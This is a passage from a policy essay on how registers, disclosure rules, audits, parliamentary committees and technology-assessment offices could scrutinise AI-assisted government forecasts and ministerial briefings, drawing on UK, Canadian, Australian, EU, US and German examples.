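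Even a complete list of AI tools would not show which advice they had influenced. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. If the ministry registered Copilot, a member of parliament reading a defence review still could not tell whether Copilot had drafted it, and the minister who signed it might not know either.

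### What other governments require

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for new automated decision systems. Officials answer a questionnaire, which gives the system a risk score and places it in one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire also covers safeguards, and scoring at least 80% on those questions lowers the risk score by 15%. This can move a system from the third level to the second, where the system may make the final decision without a person. The reduction encourages good safeguards, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate them.

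The Canadian rule applies only to decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, and to assessments that feed into them, so it doesn't cover a forecast for the finance minister. Canada's broader AI register, which it launched in November 2025 with more than 400 systems, is more useful for checking policy advice because it can include tools that don't affect an individual's case.

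Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about their general use of AI, which covers policy work, but only vaguely. The prime minister's department commits to not letting AI make the final decision on government advice and services, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*. That commitment would still allow a chatbot to write an entire submission. The social services department is more specific about its use, and APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* reports that staff use AI to summarise documents, including transcripts of Senate Estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending. The department says a person checks all output before anyone acts on it, and it plans to set up a register of its uses of AI.

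The APS AI Tracker, an independent website, saves successive versions of these statements and uses a language model to describe the changes. In February 2026, for example, it recorded that the social services department had dropped a commitment to try to protect the public from negative impacts. A careful reader would compare the original statements before accusing anyone, but few people would have known to look without the saved versions.

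The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes judging benefit claims, assessing asylum applications and influencing elections. Advice on interest rates, budgets or new laws is not on the list. The act also requires public bodies to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule does not cover ministerial briefings, because they are not published, and central bank forecasts are normally exempt because they have been through that kind of review.

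In April 2025, the White House told US agencies to keep publishing annual inventories of how they use AI. Agencies must test and monitor a system more strictly if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. This could cover some policy advice, such as model output that determines which areas receive vaccines first. But the agency decides whether the output was a principal basis, and it can usually point to an official who also considered other factors. Guidance from December 2025 requires agencies that buy language models to get basic documentation from the supplier, whatever they use the model for.

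Suppose a finance ministry in each place forecasts inflation with a model like the ECB's, and a minister's office has a language model draft a briefing on identity cards:

| Rule | Inflation forecast | Ministerial briefing |
|---|---|---|
| UK register | Exempt as a model for policy-making | Exempt if an official uses Copilot occasionally; debatable for a dedicated tool |
| Canadian impact assessment | Not covered | Not covered |
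| Australian statement | Perhaps a general mention of forecasting | A general mention of drafting or summarising |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk; no label if a person reviews it | Not high-risk; no label because it is unpublished |
| US guidance | Probably in the inventory, but without the stricter tests | The tool may be in the inventory, but not the briefing |

None of these rules would tell an outsider how accurate the forecast had been, or what the briefing left out.

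Lawmakers had a sensible reason to start with individuals. Someone who loses a benefit may never learn that a machine was involved and has few ways to challenge the decision, whereas the opposition can challenge a government's policies. But the opposition also needs to know what to challenge, and it took 21 months before a minister had to account for the £400 billion estimate, even though it came with a footnote.

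### A bill, a new regulator and a panel

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of British MPs and peers, calls for a dedicated AI law. According to UK Parliament's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), an independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, and systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use. The committee also said that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement, which fits the evidence on how poorly people correct machines.

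For policy advice, the most important proposal is the duty to disclose. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), it would apply to systems with significant effects on "individuals, groups and communities", and whoever uses one would have to give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose. A model that helps to set flood-defence spending clearly affects communities, so the duty could reach much further than the existing register. But it could also end up no wider, because the committee's examples (deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, the monitoring of workers and facial recognition) all harm identifiable people, and ministers could easily write the policy-making exemption into the new law. The committee could prevent that by asking for a clause that explicitly includes advice to ministers.

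There is currently no bill. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's two-month deadline to respond has passed without any commitments. Privacy International gave evidence to the inquiry and campaigns for regulation, but readers can easily check whether ministers met the deadline.

The campaign organisation Open Rights Group has a longer list of eight reforms, which Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) sets out in *AI and the Public Sector*. The group's *ORG and MPs calls for public sector use of AI to be regulated* quotes support from Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs. Mackenzie-Gray Scott is one of the few to mention policy-making directly, and warns of "policyslop", careless policy that comes mainly from AI, without critical thought. However, he designed most of his reforms for public services.

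Some of his proposals would still help. He would require departments to get authorisation for each specific use of an AI system, and to apply again before using it for something else. If the Department for Transport had followed such a rule in 2012, somebody would have had to ask whether its rail model was suitable for setting loans. He also wants a public register of incidents, which could cover invented citations and failed forecasts as well as wrongly refused benefits. Approvals for risky systems would expire unless regulators renewed them, which would suit language models because suppliers change them often. But a ministry can't seek authorisation for every question its officials put to Copilot. It would have to get approval for broad categories, such as summarising published documents, and these could soon become wide enough to include almost anything.

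Mackenzie-Gray Scott's method for deciding where AI is acceptable works less well for policy. He sorts tasks by how much they vary and whether errors could interfere with human rights, and considers AI most suitable for routine tasks with little risk to rights. Inflation forecasting is routine and interferes with nobody's rights, so it would count as one of the safest uses. But if a bad forecast leads a central bank to keep interest rates too high for a year, thousands of people could lose their jobs. A version for policy advice would need to account for how much damage a wrong answer could do and how long it would take anyone to notice.

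He also wants an independent authority, accountable to Parliament, that could order audits and block systems. Universities, journalists and the AI Security Institute lack that power. But blocking a forecasting model might leave a central bank without its best forecast in a crisis. For policy advice, it would be safer to let the authority demand records and publish its findings, and leave the choice of model to the people responsible for the decision.

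The government's own initiative, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, is much more modest. It includes experts from outside government and first met in March 2026. Its chair writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) that it is "not a governance body" and cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel advises project teams, ministers and the Government Digital Service. So far its project work has involved tools for public services and AI tutoring for pupils, not policy advice.

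Tennison has pointed out that public bodies find it very hard to test a language model's answers, even when the model draws on authoritative documents, because they often have no set of questions with good, correct answers to compare them with. This problem matters for briefings too. The panel could recommend that departments build such a set for policy work. Experienced officials could choose 50 old briefings, agree on what each should have contained, and test every new tool on them. The panel is due to publish an independent report at the end of its first term, but nobody has to follow its advice.

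### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Departments have little reason to object to the staff time a register requires. The UK government says most teams need three to five hours to write an ATRS record once they have the information. Even at five hours each, 1,000 records would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Collecting the information and getting approval would add to this, but a department that struggles to find out who is responsible for its own tool should want to know about that problem.

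Audits cost far more than registers or disclosure rules, and the auditors have few AI specialists. If they examined ten randomly chosen advisory systems out of 200 each year, any one system would have only a 40% chance of being audited within ten years. Auditors should therefore always examine the systems behind the most expensive decisions and choose the rest at random, so that no department can be sure of avoiding an audit.

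Security is a better reason for withholding some details. A fraudster who knows exactly what triggers a warning can avoid it, and a description of a system's design may help a hacker. The UK government's answer is to publish less detail about those parts instead of nothing. It adds that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", since a tool put at risk by a short public description probably has flaws that need fixing anyway. The fraud argument hardly applies to most policy advice, because knowing how a ministry forecasts inflation doesn't enable anyone to lower it. It does apply to defence and to tools that count the public's views, which organised groups could try to manipulate.

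Suppliers may also claim that disclosure would reveal commercial secrets. The UK government asks departments to tell suppliers before they bid what the register will contain, and says that companies selling tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this level of openness. Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests that auditors could examine the most sensitive material in private. For a ministerial briefing, the most useful facts to disclose are the prompt, the choice of documents and who was assigned to check the draft, and these belong to the department rather than the supplier.

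A stronger objection from ministers is that officials need to be able to advise them in confidence. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets departments withhold material about how they develop policy, and a wider register would probably allow the same, since the present one follows that act. But once ministers have made a decision, departments can't use this exemption for the statistics behind it. After a budget, a finance ministry could therefore publish its inflation forecast and the forecasting model's past errors but keep the briefing private. It could still disclose that a language model drafted the briefing, and which records that model searched.

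The hardest objection to answer is that these measures become box-ticking, because this has already happened, as with Parlex's unfinished register entry. Nearly all of the National Audit Office's suggested questions can be answered with "yes", as in "Is there clear accountability for safe, ethical and effective AI use?" Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes publishing impact assessments so that outsiders can criticise them, but this helps only if somebody reads them. Committees could learn more by asking a department for examples, such as the last briefing in which an official corrected the tool, along with the original draft. If the department can't produce one, the auditors should themselves choose the next 30 briefings to examine.

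## What legislatures can do

A committee that asks a department for 30 briefings needs somebody to read them. Few members of parliament have a technical background, and expecting all 650 members of the House of Commons to learn how to test a forecasting model would be unreasonable, but much of their job requires less technical skill. In June 2025 Meg Hillier and John Glen of the UK Treasury Committee questioned Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of public spending, about a figure for how much councils would be able to spend. In seven questions, they got him to confirm that the figure assumed councils would raise council tax by the maximum of 5%. They needed only arithmetic and long experience of government budgets, which Glen had gained partly as a Treasury minister. The committee had also heard from three outside economists eight days earlier.

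A legislature's questions work only if the witness knows the answer and has to give it. In *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* (1918), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials' power rests on both their specialist training and the facts they learn on the job, such as what is in the files. A parliament can match the training by calling its own experts. It can get the facts only if it has the right to inspect documents and question officials under oath, which the German parliament lacked at the time. Weber wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, since a majority that supports the government has little reason to embarrass it. He expected that the threat of an inquiry would usually be enough.

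This was an unusual position. *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics* (Palonen, 2004) counts Weber among just a few Germans who argued for parliamentary government during the First World War. In a passage translated in Harper's *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), Weber attributes officials' resistance to a legislature's own experts to a "pure lust for power". That seems too harsh, because officials may also fear that they can't advise a minister frankly if the opposition will read what they wrote.

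Weber assumed that officials had the knowledge they withheld. Officials who use a commercial language model may not know how it works or what it was trained on, because the supplier holds that information. A legislature whose right of inquiry covers only the ministry could therefore question honest officials and still not get the answer.

### Judging an expert without being one

Even with full access, a parliament has to choose between experts who disagree. Suppose a ministry's AI system forecasts that a housing subsidy will produce 40,000 extra homes, and a university's model forecasts 5,000. A member of parliament who can't rerun either model has to use other evidence to decide which experts to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' ratings of their competence,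 their interests, and their track records.

Novices usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks a debate can still help them. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A chatbot makes this test almost worthless because it can nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal. In the British persuasion experiment, about three in ten of the claims made by the most persuasive chatbot were wrong.

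Agreement between experts is more useful, but only if they are at least partly independent. Let $H$ be the claim that the subsidy will produce at least 30,000 homes, and let $A$ and $B$ mean that two advisers endorse it. A member who hears both should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a legislator thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and consults two advisers that each endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the second adviser is independent, its endorsement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second adviser is the same language model under another brand name and always agrees with the first, its endorsement adds no information, and the probability stays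 at 80% even if ten more copies agree.

Goldman shows that a second adviser's agreement adds no evidence if it is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, even if the second isn't an exact copy. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere between exact copies and independent advisers, because they learn from much of the same text. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when a claim is true and 60% when it is false, its agreement raises the probability that the claim is true to only about 86%.

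A language model's nearest equivalent to a qualification is a benchmark score. A degree is reasonable evidence of a person's competence because someone who has mastered the basics of economics can usually apply them to a new question. But a language model may do well on a test of facts about taxation and still miss the main objection to a particular tax. The supplier may also have replaced the version that was tested.

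A member can more easily investigate the interests behind advice. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Although an AI system has no career to protect, its supplier has products to sell, and the official who writes the prompt may want a particular answer. A member should therefore ask who paid for the advice and what the prompt said.

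Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could judge a prediction that Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it by looking up. People can check weather and inflation forecasts in the same way, but not estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide or of the effects of a tax that no country has tried. For the housing subsidy, it would help if the ministry had published dated forecasts for earlier subsidies.

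Some philosophers reply that a novice can't apply these tests reliably without some expertise. They have a point, at least for AI. Members can't tell whether two advisers are independent unless they find out which models each uses, and they may not realise that three years of good forecasts prove little. They therefore need someone on their staff who knows these things.

### Congress's research office and its relatives

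In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide this kind of help. The table compares it with the main bodies that do similar work now.

| Body | Main work | Staff | Who sets its agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–95 | Long studies for congressional committees | About 140, plus contractors | Board of 12 legislators, half from each party |
| US Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, since 2019 | Technology assessments, audits and advice | More than 100 | Congress, through laws and requests, and the office itself |
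| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | Short briefings that outside experts review | A small team, plus doctoral students on placements | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts |
| European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, since 1987 | Studies, many by outside researchers | A small secretariat | Panel of 27 members of the parliament |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, since 1990 | Long studies and shorter papers | Scientists at a research institute under contract | A Bundestag committee, by agreement among the parties |

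The OTA produced about 750 studies, some of which challenged the government. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but outside reviewers supported it and the OTA refused. The OTA's supporters credited its study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million, enough to fund the office for about 17 years, though such savings are hard to verify.

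Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the OTA the following year. They had promised to cut Congress's own costs, and the OTA cost about $22 million a year, or about 1% of the legislature's budget. Critics also complained that its studies took too long, often about two years, and some conservatives had distrusted it since the missile-defence dispute. Its board had equal numbers from each party, which kept individual studies fairly balanced but couldn't protect the budget from a majority vote. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it.

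Its closest successor is part of the Government Accountability Office, a much larger organisation, which should make it harder to abolish. The head of the office serves a single 15-year term, and the office has a legal right to agencies' records. It used that right to check the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI for cybersecurity, and reported in 2024 that one of the two systems listed wasn't AI. But the office's size doesn't guarantee its funding. In 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed cutting its whole budget by almost half, although Congress did not go through with it.

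The European bodies have less money and fewer powers, but they can be quick. The German office gave the Bundestag a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, less than five months after the chatbot came out. The British office's briefings are only a few pages long, so busy members may read them.

All five mostly study technologies in general. A paper on how language models work would help a member ask better questions about a briefing on identity cards, but it wouldn't reveal that the briefing's search started in 2020. To find that out, a legislature needs people who have access to individual pieces of advice and examine them.

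### Summoning people and papers

A committee of the House of Commons can call for "persons, papers and records", but in practice it can't punish anyone who refuses. In April 2019 the House admonished Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, for refusing to give evidence to a committee. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. Committees can't order ministers to attend, although ministers usually do. Under government guidance, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and are not supposed to disclose the advice they gave. So a committee could ask whether a department uses chatbots, but it might not get a briefing that a chatbot drafted.

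The House as a whole has more power. In November 2017 it ordered the government to hand over its analyses of how Brexit would affect 58 sectors of the economy. The government supplied about 850 pages, and the next month David Davis, then Brexit secretary, told a committee that there were no impact assessments. So the order showed that the work was much less substantial than he had implied. But the motion passed only because the government didn't vote against it, and a government with a secure majority can normally defeat such a motion.

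Germany has adopted Weber's solution. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can require it to set up a committee of inquiry, which can take evidence much as a criminal court does. According to the Bundestag's *Scrutiny of the government*, these committees almost always examine the government's work. German courts also make ministers answer parliamentary questions properly, as the legal scholar Greg Taylor explains in *Ways of Making You Talk*. He contrasts this with Australia, where the executive often gets away with withholding information it is legally obliged to provide.

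Legislatures find it harder to get evidence from suppliers based abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. The committee got some of Facebook's internal documents that year, but only because an American businessman who had obtained them in a lawsuit happened to be visiting London. A department that buys a language model could avoid this problem by requiring the supplier, in the contract, to answer Parliament's questions.

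Committees can also get good explanations without a confrontation. Each member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee sends the Treasury Committee a written report every year and answers questions in person. Megan Greene's *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026) goes through her votes one by one. In March 2025, for example, a statistical model at the Bank attributed the economic slowdown to both weak demand and weak supply, but she put more weight on supply. In June, the staff showed her two opposite outcomes for growth as equally likely, but she gave more weight to the worse one because of surveys and reports from the Bank's regional agents.

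Alan Taylor (2026), in his *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, used much of the same evidence but voted to cut rates at four meetings between September 2025 and February 2026 where Greene voted to hold. In November 2025 he disagreed with the Bank's central projection because he thought the economy had more spare capacity. He also criticises the Bank for relying on market interest rates in its forecasts, because he thinks this forced staff to assume a recovery in demand that never came.

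Members of parliament can compare the two reports, ask Greene and Taylor about the difference, and see over the next two years who was closer. This is in effect Goldman's track-record test, and they can apply it without running a model. The Treasury Committee could also ask for one more sentence in each report, saying whether any AI forecast changed the member's vote or contained a warning that the member discounted. The public record for the ECB's machine-learning forest does not include this information.

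The arrangement would be hard to apply to ministers. Nine people with one vote each can explain their votes separately, but a cabinet has to defend its decisions together. If a minister told a committee that they had disagreed with the Treasury's forecast, newspapers would soon report the disagreement.

### The right to run the Treasury's model

A British law once gave the public the right to use the government's main economic model. Schedule 5 of the Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury to keep a model that could forecast output, unemployment, prices, earnings and the balance of payments. Anyone could run it with their own assumptions during office hours, for a reasonable fee. The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year and analyse the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct. The Bank of England did a similar analysis in its evaluation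 half a century later.

Officials called it the "Bray" schedule, after Jeremy Bray, a Labour member of parliament and mathematician who had been asking about the model for some time. In February 1975 a minister told him that the model's manual had been in the House of Commons Library since December 1974 (Hansard, 1975). In October another minister admitted that the Treasury did not yet have an adequate model of the monetary sector (Hansard, 1975).

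By January 1978 five commercial computer companies and three university computer centres had copies of the model, and anyone could buy a technical manual for £1.50. But Hansard (1978) also records that users had to supply the "forward data", meaning their own figures for the future. Most members of parliament, unlike economists, could not do this, so they were badly placed to use the right Parliament had won. Hansard (1976) shows that the Treasury offered them no special facilities, only the reduced royalty it also charged universities and charities.

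The schedule nearly came up for change after the Conservatives took office in 1979. Battishill (1979), in *Industry Act Amendments*, quotes a senior colleague who had wondered about relieving ministers of "the discomforts of publishing forecasts" but decided that the legal requirements were loose enough to "let sleeping dogs lie". The Chancellor was less sure, but the schedule survived until the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* repealed it and gave forecasting to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR).

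Anyone can still download the model's code from the OBR for free, but running it requires a commercial program. The law no longer requires publication, which depends instead on the OBR's agreement with the Treasury about their shared models. OBR (2025) describes that agreement as not legally binding.

The most durable result of the 1975 act is probably the ITEM Club, a forecasting group sponsored by the accountancy firm EY. EY ITEM Club (2025) describes itself as the only non-governmental forecaster that uses the Treasury's model, which is little regular use after nearly 50 years. The right to run the model was most useful when someone was paid to exercise it. From 1983 to 1999, a publicly funded bureau at the University of Warwick tested the Treasury's model alongside rival models and published comparisons that other economists could use.

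Access to the code also reveals less than Bray may have hoped. The OBR explains that its forecasts come mainly from its own judgements, which staff feed into the model, and that two forecasters using the same model could reach very different results. A committee can learn a lot just by establishing what a model was for. In 1999 an Australian Senate committee examined the modelling behind a business tax reform. The modelling was designed to estimate how activity would shift between industries, not the effect on the whole economy (Parliament of Australia, 1999), so it would have been wrong to quote it as evidence about growth.

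### An equivalent for AI

A public-model law would be fairly easy to apply to a machine-learning forecast like the ECB's. The government would publish the code, the settings, and the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, leaving out anything confidential. It should also publish its own assumptions about the future, so that users don't have to invent them, as users had to in 1978.

The code for the OBR's model takes up only 32 kilobytes. A leading language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and its supplier usually won't release it. For a tool that drafts briefings, the law would instead need to guarantee access to the version of the model the department uses, the department's standing instructions, and the documents the tool searches. A tester could then ask the tool new questions and see what it leaves out.

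This would cost little in computing. If a tester asked 50 policy questions ten times with a minister who favours the policy and ten times with one who opposes it, the 1,000 answers would cost £100 at 10 pence each. Reading them at three minutes each would take 50 hours, so the main expense would be staff.

The House of Commons has a Scrutiny Unit, whose economists, accountants and lawyers help committees read departments' spending plans and draft laws. Adding six people who can test models would cost £720,000 a year, at £120,000 each including overheads. If each review takes 30 working days, they could do about 40 a year. The cancelled rail contract cost taxpayers at least £50 million. The six wouldn't catch every error like that one, but preventing one about every 70 years would cover their cost.

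The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 guidelines on AI in parliaments would help a legislature manage such a team, since they cover training, risk and human oversight. But they are mainly about parliaments' own use of AI, so a parliament could follow all of them and still be unable to examine a forecast from its finance ministry.

The team would also need a legal right to test what departments use. Part 1 of the 2011 act is a precedent. It entitles the OBR to any government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations from the people who hold that information. But Parliament gave this power to a body within the executive but independent of ministers, and ministers would resist giving the same power to staff who work for their opponents.

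That resistance is partly justified. If officials expect a committee's staff to read their prompts, some will phrase them less candidly, and others may switch to a chatbot on their own phones. The testers could reduce this risk by working in private, waiting until ministers have announced a decision, and publishing only what they found about the method. They could report, for example, that a tool left out all debates before 2020, without revealing what the official advised.

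A majority could steer the testers away from its own government's weakest advice, while the opposition could use them only to look for embarrassing mistakes. Germany chooses topics by agreement, which protects the office's reputation but lets any party block an awkward subject. For tests of individual models, dividing up the choice would be better. Out of 40 reviews, the majority might pick 15 and the opposition 15, with the other ten drawn at random. This would not stop a future majority from cutting the budget, as Congress did in 1995.

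Mandatory disclosure would be much cheaper, and recent answers to Parliament suggest that it's needed. In April 2026 a member asked the housing ministry whether it had used AI to help draft legislation or policy in the past year. The ministry replied that all staff had access to Microsoft Copilot and that its output needed checking, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026). Quite possibly, nobody in the ministry knew which policies Copilot had helped to draft. Clive Brooke, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers were using AI to answer parliamentary questions, and The New World's *Are government ministers turning to AI?* found the reply unclear.

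Departments should have to report AI use only if they used it to choose the evidence, produce a number or draft the options, and they should name the tool and describe what it searched. If they had to disclose every use, the same sentence would soon appear in every document. Ministers could include this information in the statement of expected effects that accompanies each bill. Officials would then have to keep a record of their AI use as they worked, because they couldn't reconstruct it a year later.

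### Using AI to check AI

Six testers could do more with AI tools of their own, and some scrutiny bodies already use them. In May 2026 the House of Commons office that handles written questions got a feature that finds earlier questions with at least 80% similarity, for staff to review (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026). The Spectator Australia puts the cost of answering a question at £150 to £240, and reports that some members see the tool as a way to avoid scrutiny. Their worry is reasonable, because a member may repeat a question on purpose after a minister has dodged it. A similarity score doesn't show this, so staff need to read the earlier answer as well as the earlier question.

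The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent British body that reviews the evidence for new regulations, has tried using AI for work closer to checking advice. The committee (2025) reported that AI was very useful for taking minutes and searching hundreds of its past opinions, and could write acceptable first drafts of routine documents. But AI could not find the critical weaknesses in a department's analysis or judge whether the assumptions made sense for the policy.

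The hardest part was deciding how critical the AI should be. With strict instructions it objected to everything, and with lenient ones it missed real gaps. In a set of documents with 200 assumptions, 20 of them unsound, a strict checker might flag 18 of the unsound ones along with 90 sound ones. Five out of six warnings would then be false alarms, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. A lenient checker might flag 8 unsound assumptions and 9 sound ones, which is a manageable list but leaves out 12 unsound assumptions.

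The Regulatory Policy Committee published no error rates, and models have improved a great deal since December 2025, so a newer one might well do better. The committee could find out by running one on old analyses whose faults are already known, and its archive of past opinions would be ideal for this. It is also considering training a system on the archive, but acknowledges that the system might only get better at imitating the committee's style. The committee should keep some opinions out of the training data so that it can test whether the system has also got better at finding faults.

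The committee is also considering whether to let departments try an AI checker before they formally submit their work. This could catch basic mistakes while they are easy to fix. But the committee points out that officials could also learn to write whatever satisfies the checker. If departments can resubmit a document until it passes, reviewers will learn very little from a pass. They would need a second set of checks that departments can't practise on.

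The same applies if Parliament's review tool runs on the model that drafted the document, because it may miss the same things. Parliament can test for this with old briefings whose omissions people have already found. Suppose the department's tool and Parliament's tool each miss 20% of the omissions. If their mistakes are independent, only about 4% of the omissions will get past both tools. If 15% get past both, Parliament's tool finds just a quarter of what the department's tool missed, and the committee would do better to try a different model or give the briefing to a person who knows the subject.
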